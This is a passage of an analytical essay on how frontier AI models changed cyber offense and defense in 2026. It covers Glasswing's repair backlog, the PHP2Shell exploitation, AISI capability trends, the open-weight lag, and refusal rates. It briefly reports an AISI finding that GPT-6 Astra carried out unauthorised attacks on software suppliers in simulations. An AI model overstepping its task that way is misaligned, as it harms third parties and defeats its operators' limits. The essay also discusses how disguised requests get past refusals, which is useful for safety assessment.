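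An older question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. This hardly tests their judgement, because an event with a 20% chance would also fail to happen four times out of five.

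### Weak links in the estimates

A benchmark score is an uncertain guide to what a model can do against a real target, as Booz Allen's comparison of planted and genuine flaws suggested. Murray and colleagues also had to simplify the scores. They ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best system they knew of had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113 and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones.

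Some links between benchmark tasks and attacks are even weaker. The model uses Cybench scores to estimate how often victims pay, partly because some Cybench tasks involve encryption. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark.

Averaging the views of several experts helps only if they make different mistakes. If each expert's typical error is σ, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the typical error of an average of *n* experts is:

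**σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)**

Averaging the estimates of nine experts cuts the typical error by two-thirds if their errors are unrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it by only about 25%, and adding more experts could never raise that above about 29%. Murray and colleagues' experts probably shared some errors, since they all worked from the same baseline figures.

The problem is likely to be worse when five simulated experts are all the same model. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) suggests that language models may have learned enough from research papers and threat reports to give useful estimates. But if those reports leave out quiet, successful attacks, every simulated expert will have learned from the same incomplete record.

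The model also treats its factors as independent. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the authors' online summary of the project, objected that attacks could multiply if they became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more as losses grew. The commenter thought experts could better account for these reactions by estimating total damage directly. The authors agreed that assuming independence was a limitation, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. They hope to use both methods and compare the results, which seems sensible because a large gap would show that the model had left something out.

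Attacks on shared systems are particularly hard to fit into separate scenarios. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how an attacker might corrupt the documents that an electricity company's AI assistant relies on. The assistant could then recommend an unsafe action, and other tools could reuse the false information and spread the failure to neighbouring systems. A model that assigns a fixed amount of damage to one victim would leave out most of that harm.

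Rare, very large attacks cause a similar problem. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack, about as costly as NotPetya, from 1% to 2%. That adds an average of $100 million a year in losses, nearly as much as the total in the ransomware scenario without AI. Most decades would still pass without such an attack, so nobody could tell from the record whether the chance was 1% or 2%. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extremes separately, as GovAI has done for computer worms.

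### Estimates from before Mythos

Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and some of the reasoning behind their estimates is now out of date. In the scenario about a major electricity company, the simulated experts repeatedly said that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits. In the ransomware discussion, some human experts argued that AI would not help intruders gain fuller control of a machine unless it could find zero-days. Mythos Preview has since found such zero-days in Linux.

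The saturated level may be a better guide to the models of late 2026, but it is still limited by the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Two models that solve every task get the same score, even if one can break into a much better-defended network. If a stronger model raised the chance of success at each of the nine ransomware steps to 95%, the whole attack would succeed 63% of the time, about ten times as often as without AI. This figure is not a forecast, because few companies would leave their defences unchanged for long if attacks succeeded that often.

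### What holds up when the inputs change

The absolute losses in the ransomware scenario depend heavily on uncertain baseline figures. Murray and colleagues put the number of criminal groups between 1 and 40. They estimate 350 attempts a year from past successes by assuming that about 10% of attacks succeed, but they later calculate a success rate of 6.4%. Using that rate would raise the estimate to about 550 attempts a year, above their upper limit of 500.

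The relative increase is less sensitive to these errors. With 40 groups instead of 10, yearly harm would be about $417 million without AI, and the same proportional changes would raise it to about $1 billion, roughly two and a half times as much. The increase would be different if AI brought in more newcomers than the simulated experts assumed, and the human experts' higher estimates imply that it would.

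The direction of the change is also fairly robust in this scenario, because the human and simulated experts agreed on it and several factors contribute to it. Defenders would have to cut attackers' chance of success from 11% to about 4.4% to cancel the increase from the AI of late 2025. Comparisons between scenarios are much less reliable, because the way simulated experts state their uncertainty can turn an increase into a decrease.

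The attackers in this scenario exploit publicly known flaws at companies with ordinary defences, so the estimated increase doesn't depend on criminals getting models as capable as Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra.

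## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws in their own software. A model that is better at finding flaws adds to harm only if attackers exploit those flaws before defenders fix them. Murray and colleagues instead assumed that attackers got better AI while defenders carried on as before.

### The case for defenders

Bruce Schneier expects defenders to gain in the long run because attackers can no longer use a flaw once someone fixes it. A single fix can protect everyone who uses the program. If developers search for flaws before they release the program, the ones they find and fix never reach users.

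For this to work, someone has to write each patch and users have to install it. Developers also have to remove flaws faster than they add new ones, which may get harder as AI helps them write more code.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), written before language models could do this kind of work, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied the more general question of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of attacks on software flaws, extra investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

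A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. Defenders repair a share *r* of the flaws they find. On average, the number left for attackers to use is:

**usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − r × p)**

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
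|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In this model, better discovery tools can end up helping defenders only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find. If they repair only half, the number of usable flaws keeps rising however good both sides become. If they repair everything they find, better tools help attackers at first and then help defenders much more.

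The calculation assumes that the two sides find different flaws by chance. Attackers and defenders with similar models will probably find many of the same ones, which helps whoever searches first. That is a good reason to give defenders early access to a strong model, as long as they can use the extra time to fix the flaws.

In a RUSI commentary, Aybars Tuncdogan argues that the main danger comes before defenders adapt. Tuncdogan expects that once both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will depend on things AI can't yet do, such as recruiting an insider.

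Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, are less optimistic about defenders. They argue that attackers can tolerate many failures because a few successes make up for them. Since safeguards won't stop someone who controls an open-weight model, they want defenders to build hacking agents and keep them in audited cyber ranges. But defenders can also tolerate failures when they search their own code, because a failed attempt uses only computing time, so the argument is stronger for systems that nobody is checking.

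### How long exploits last

Zero-day exploits used to stay useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery, according to a RAND finding cited by RUSI. An attacker could therefore collect exploits and save them for when they were most valuable.

Over the long run, the average size of such a collection is the number of exploits the attacker adds each year times the average number of years each one lasts. A group that adds two a year, each lasting 6.9 years, would have about 14. If AI let the group add ten a year and nothing else changed, it would have 69. But if defenders' use of AI also cut the average lifetime to one year, the group would have ten, fewer than the original 14.

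Shorter lifetimes for flaws could still increase attacks for a while, even as attackers' collections of exploits shrink, because an attacker who expects a flaw to disappear soon has less reason to save the exploit.

### Project Glasswing's repairs

Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders a head start. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first month and later added about 150 organisations.

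The repairs came much more slowly, at least in open-source software. The figures come from two versions of Anthropic's dashboard.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers fixed about 3.2 of these flaws a day between the two dates. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. Some of the backlog is less worrying because maintainers consider those flaws too minor to fix, and they may have fixed others without Anthropic hearing about it.

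Critics often cite a much lower number of fixed flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count of 217, which comes from Anthropic's public ledger instead of its dashboard. Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of the models' 37,966 findings, so maintainers couldn't have fixed them. Dividing 217 by all the findings gives 0.6%, which understates how often maintainers fix the flaws reported to them.

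The ledger also leaves out much of the project. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. In May, Anthropic said that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic is the source for these successes, but they are consistent with the idea that large companies can keep up with a tool that is better at finding flaws.

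Volunteers who maintain software have a harder time patching flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches, according to an article on longform.social. Anthropic is also held back because people can't check possible flaws as fast as its models find them.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) announces free, regular scans for projects that sign up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) objects that the service leaves maintainers to work out which reports are real. For example, curl's developers decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they received did not describe vulnerabilities.

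There is little sign so far that reporting so many flaws has given attackers many new targets. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. But attackers have had only a few weeks to exploit the newest flaws, and some attacks go unnoticed.

### Organisations that repair their own code

Mozilla shows how well this can go. In a single release, it fixed the 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found. At the time, other open-source projects had fixed few of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, and Firefox normally updates itself, so most users get fixes without doing anything.

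The British government reported a smaller pilot in June 2026. Its cyber coordination centre ran a series of hackathons with NCSC and AISI in which teams used AI to search the government's public code. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* says the teams produced 407 findings, including flaws that could have let attackers get past a login, see private data or run their own code on a server. The models were good at spotting how weaknesses in separate services could combine into one attack.

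Government departments checked the findings and fixed all the critical flaws. Officials concluded that the choice of model mattered less than an organised process in which people decided which findings were real and which to fix first. The pilot covered public code that the government controlled, so it provides little evidence about hospitals or councils that depend on a supplier's closed software. The government plans to test closed systems next.

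### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of certain kinds, which finding and patching flaws one at a time cannot do. A computer checks each step of a mathematical proof that the program has a particular property for every input the proof covers. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

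In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first. In one example from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Claude proved that certain test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

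A proof that code is free of certain flaws protects against them better than a patch does, because attackers can't find flaws that don't exist, however good their models become. But the proof covers only what people thought to specify. The zero-day that Google caught criminals preparing to use in May was a logic error in a login system, and a proof about memory errors would not have ruled it out. Most software has no such proofs yet, and someone has to redo them when the code changes.

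### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders and attackers raced over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that more than 70% of websites use by some estimates. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let someone run code on a web server without logging in.

PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. They couldn't agree on a fix because the options risked breaking other software or creating new problems. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, so the work kept stalling.

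AI-assisted audits ended the delay. After researchers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's services to examine PHP, someone at the security company Calif reported both flaws on August 11. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them. The reports showed how serious the problem was, and the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, made the repair its top priority. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But if several teams could find the same flaws with AI, an attacker might soon have found them too.

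The patch still took ten weeks, and news of the flaw leaked shortly before the fix was released. Rumours began to spread on social media around October 19. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. The PHP Foundation also accuses Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, of releasing it early and giving attackers a chance to study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. The Foundation brought its own release forward by a day, to October 21.

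Some attackers may have known about the flaws even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to use them came on October 17.

Governments and companies around the world took websites offline on October 21, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely (EconoTimes, *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research*, 2026). Japanese banks went offline too. These shutdowns did harm even where no attacker would have got in.

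*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful ones. Palo Alto Networks' research team linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim two days later. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to break into.

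Real victims appeared by the end of the month. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) cites the monitoring company GreyNoise, which reports at least six successful attacks, and the security company Dream, which describes a more serious campaign by a suspected Chinese group. The group listed about 19,000 firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network, and narrowed them to 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. It broke into 24 of them, mostly on October 23 and 24. It needed a second flaw, in Linux, to take full control.

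On 22 of the firewalls, the group only left itself a way back in. It concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the American government, and took login details and private keys. Dream thinks the group probably still had access to that organisation's network. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) puts the total at 25 firewall and management servers and reports that Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on a few of its customers.

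Dream found traces of Claude Code and of two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. A skilled group might have carried out the attack without them. But the attack went beyond phishing or scanning, because the attackers built their own version of the exploit for one kind of firewall and used it within three days of the patch.

Six weeks later, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The number of confirmed break-ins was tiny compared with the 5.1 million internet addresses known to run PHP. Defenders had ten weeks to prepare a patch, and many acted within hours of its release. They were also lucky that the flaws were hard to use, since an exploit usually had to be adapted to each kind of target. But Trail of Bits has an unpublished exploit that its chief executive says works on ordinary servers. If criminals build one like it, unpatched websites could still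 face mass attacks.

### Old devices, hospitals and small firms

PHP's developers patched only the versions they still support. Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. The AI-assisted audits publicized the flaw without fixing these systems, so their owners are safer only if they replace the software or take it off the internet.

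Devices are a particular problem because their owners often don't know what software is inside. A company usually can't replace the PHP in its firewall and has to wait for the manufacturer to do it. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device or gone out of business, the only real fix is to buy a new one. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SC Media UK to expect many months of new attacks using the PHP flaws.

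A hospital may keep a scanner for more than a decade and need the manufacturer's approval before changing its software. It also can't shut down essential systems for a day while it waits for a patch, as a website's owner can. A small firm may have no one responsible for checking for new patches. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, notes that an organisation's size might greatly affect how quickly it could respond to the PHP flaws. Patching took a median of 43 days in Verizon's latest data, far longer than the attackers in Dream's report needed.

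Running rare software used to give some of these organisations a little protection. Zhuo and colleagues explain that an exploit costs about as much to write for a rare program as for a popular one, so attackers concentrated on popular software. Suppose 20 small clinics use the same booking system, and an attacker could make $1,000 from each, or $20,000 in total. The attacker would lose money if the exploit took $50,000 of expert labour, but would profit if an AI system could write it for $500. Zhuo and colleagues also expect attackers to use neglected systems to get into better-protected ones connected to them.

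The average effect of AI on defenders could therefore hide large differences between them. For example, 100 large companies might each have a 10% chance per year of an attack that costs them $10 million, while 10,000 small companies each have a 1% chance of one that costs them $200,000. If AI halved the risk for the large companies and tripled it for the small ones, total expected losses would fall from $120 million to $110 million, but the expected number of victims would rise from 110 to 305.

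## Whether the remaining limits will last

By December 2026, four main limits still gave reason to doubt that AI could carry out hard attacks. Models had not beaten the best-protected products in Irregular's tests, and they were hardly better than earlier models at avoiding detection. AISI had not yet tested them against a security team trying to stop them. Most criminals also could not freely use the strongest models, because the developers restricted access.

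These limits are reassuring only if they last, and some earlier ones were overcome quickly. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the NCSC reported on March 30, 2026 that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, though none had finished. The models did much worse at stages for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), and when they had to manage several processes at once.

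Eight days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones. By September, GPT-6 Astra had found a flaw in an up-to-date phone by reverse-engineering its software, according to Irregular. Irregular also gave Astra ten long attack scenarios that required it to plan and recover from mistakes. Astra completed nine at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

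AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than its earlier ranges, but Astra and its successor solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI had seen more test results than almost anyone and still underestimated the models. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, whom Constantin quotes, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### What models still struggle with

The limit on hardened targets already has exceptions. Woodward and Rogoyski concluded in August 2026 that AI helps attackers exploit existing gaps but "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". Within a few weeks, OpenAI reported that Astra had broken out of the official release of a widely used browser, an attack that good security habits would not have prevented. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges, which is some evidence for the limit, but seven is a small sample.

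The evidence that models are bad at avoiding detection is stronger. Astra did only slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's evasion tests, although it averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with Sol's 85%. NCSC said in March that models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, and Google said much the same about the automated attacks it found in November.

Staying hidden matters less if nobody is watching, or if the attack is over before anyone responds. Models can also get around some automatic defences. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model did so in some runs on newer AISI ranges, which had real-time antivirus software, signed network traffic and patched machines.

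Nobody knows how well the strongest models would do against a good security team, since AISI's ranges have not included one. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences. Defenders could use AI too, but Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up.

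### AISI's time horizon

AISI tracks progress with a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 80%. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains the calculation.

AISI tests models on self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on every exercise and works out how long a task can take an expert before the model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer was 16 minutes, so AISI expects it to succeed on 80% of similar tasks that take an expert that long.

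If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, its growth over a year is:

**yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ d)**

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow in two years to about 2.1 hours at the slower rate and 9.2 hours at the faster one.

Two other groups have made similar estimates. METR measures time horizons on software tasks, a broader category that overlaps with hacking. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

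| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The time horizons are harder to compare. Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks of roughly three hours, but it required only a 50% success rate.

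### The models that beat the trend

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's trends implied, because they solved nearly all of AISI's six longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the limit on how much text it could read and write.

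AISI can't say how far above the trend the two models are, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. A model that could reliably do 15-hour tasks would score about the same as one that could do 100-hour tasks. It is also unclear whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and the scores don't show what made them improve.

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task probably also hides some of the progress. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but newer models gain more from extra tokens. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

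### Extending the trend

The best reason to expect rapid growth to continue is that several ways of measuring it give similar results. AISI's estimate also doesn't depend on any one model. Leaving out any single model from before Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. Extending the February trend would have underestimated April's models.

But AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction or a fixed law. It relies on few models and, for the longest tasks, few human timings. The true time horizon is shorter than it looks if those six tasks suit AI unusually well, and longer if they are unusually hard for it.

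Rising costs could slow AI progress. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 8 to 43. They also point to shortages of computer chips and to levels of debt that few other industries would tolerate. If investors stopped paying for larger models, developers would have to find cheaper ways to improve models or accept slower progress.

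Even if time horizons keep growing, some of the remaining limits might not fall at the same rate. AISI's exercises don't test whether a model can stay hidden from a security team, and Irregular's results suggest that evasion doesn't improve at the same rate as other skills. The growth in time horizons is therefore better evidence of how long an attack a model can run than of whether a security team would catch it.

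### How far behind open-weight models are

Even if progress at the leading companies stopped, attackers would still benefit as similar models became available without restrictions. In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how long that takes, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same tests, matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results, and compared their release dates.

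The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short exercises, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On AISI's ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than exercises.

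Other estimates are close to the upper end. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability, not just hacking, to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the best model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle. An attacker using the weaker model is at a real disadvantage, but many victims are too poorly protected for it to matter.

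### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. TechInformed later reported that the company had published the model's weights under a custom licence. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together before the weights came out and reported their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

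Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. It was much further behind at writing exploits. It scored 32% on 41 flaws from ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but that score includes credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 never got its own code to run, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

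Kimi K3's failure on all 41 flaws is fairly clear evidence that it could rarely, if ever, fully exploit one. If it had a 7% chance with each flaw, it would fail on all 41 only about 5% of the time. So in July, an attacker with an open-weight model could sometimes get through a weakly defended network but could not expect the model to write a complete browser exploit.

### Whether an open equivalent appeared

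Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, one that matched it should have appeared between August and November. AISI warned in July that it couldn't use its estimate of the lag to predict when a match would appear, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were such large jumps that open-weight developers might take longer to catch up.

One did appear by the end of that period, at least for attacks on simulated networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. The weights came out five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap between openly available and closed models had stayed roughly the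 same while openly available models had become more capable.

On one of the new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equally good, since a model with a true success rate of 40% would succeed at most twice in ten attempts about 17% of the time. Matching a closed model on ranges also doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro can find and exploit zero-days in browsers, which was Mythos Preview's most worrying ability.

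Neither model completed Zero Energy. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of when an open-weight model might.

| Closed model | Release or announcement | Open equivalent, if the lag stays at 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 |
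| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March to June 2027 |

These dates could easily be wrong, since one correct forecast is little evidence that the lag is stable. Moonshot and its rivals could also stop publishing their best models' weights.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also needs a computer that can run it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many criminals would have to rent powerful machines, which costs money and may leave records. But the cost is unlikely to stop them. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost about $42.

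### Restricted access and refusals

Companies use restricted release to give defenders a strong model before attackers can get it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections. It then limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before extending access to more defenders.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

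Vetted access is meant to avoid some of this harm by giving approved defenders a more permissive model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* describes two levels of OpenAI's programme, Daybreak. The lower level provides GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its external filters, and the higher level provides a special version called GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 2% for the lower-level version and 1.5% for ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing those filters therefore barely changed the share of these requests that Sol answered.

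Refusals are meant to stop everyone else from getting that help. GPT-5.6 Sol answered hardly any of the requests Axios describes, but it refused only 59% of those in OpenAI's misuse tests. The misuse tests used disguised requests, which a model may accept even if it refuses plain ones.

Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, so the share that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but it wouldn't stop a persistent attacker by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's monitoring of accounts should make repeated attempts harder. The test results don't show how often real attackers succeed against all these protections together.

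Refusing a user's request also doesn't prevent harmful actions that a model takes without being asked. OpenAI reported that Astra never went after tempting targets outside its task. But AISI found in September that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The two results come from different tests, and together they are a reason not to rely on either alone.

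### Whether the delay is long enough

A delay of a few months is useful if defenders can repair their systems in that time. PHP's developers took ten weeks to release a patch after the August reports, and organisations in Verizon's data typically took another 43 days to install patches, for a total of just under four months. A four-month delay would therefore leave almost no time to spare, even if someone found the flaw on the first day, and half of the organisations would still not have installed the patch. A seven-month delay would give the slower ones about three more months.

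The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month of 2026, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) takes the strain on security teams that October as a sign that the system was working, because it meant more people and money were going into repairs. Lambert also expects the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

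The case against relying on the delay is that it ends for good once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove any safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks in the first place. Some equipment will also never get a patch, so for those systems the delay only postpones the problem.

Some attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models, because illegal resellers sell them access to closed ones. On November 24, NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). NCSC blamed the spread of automated attack software, combined with cheap open models or access from these resellers. The rise doesn't necessarily contradict the experts who had seen no overall rise in exploitation, because some attackers may have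 switched to AI from older methods.

NCSC added that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. That fits the view that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights only in November, so most of the attacks NCSC described must have used weaker models or closed models accessed illegally.
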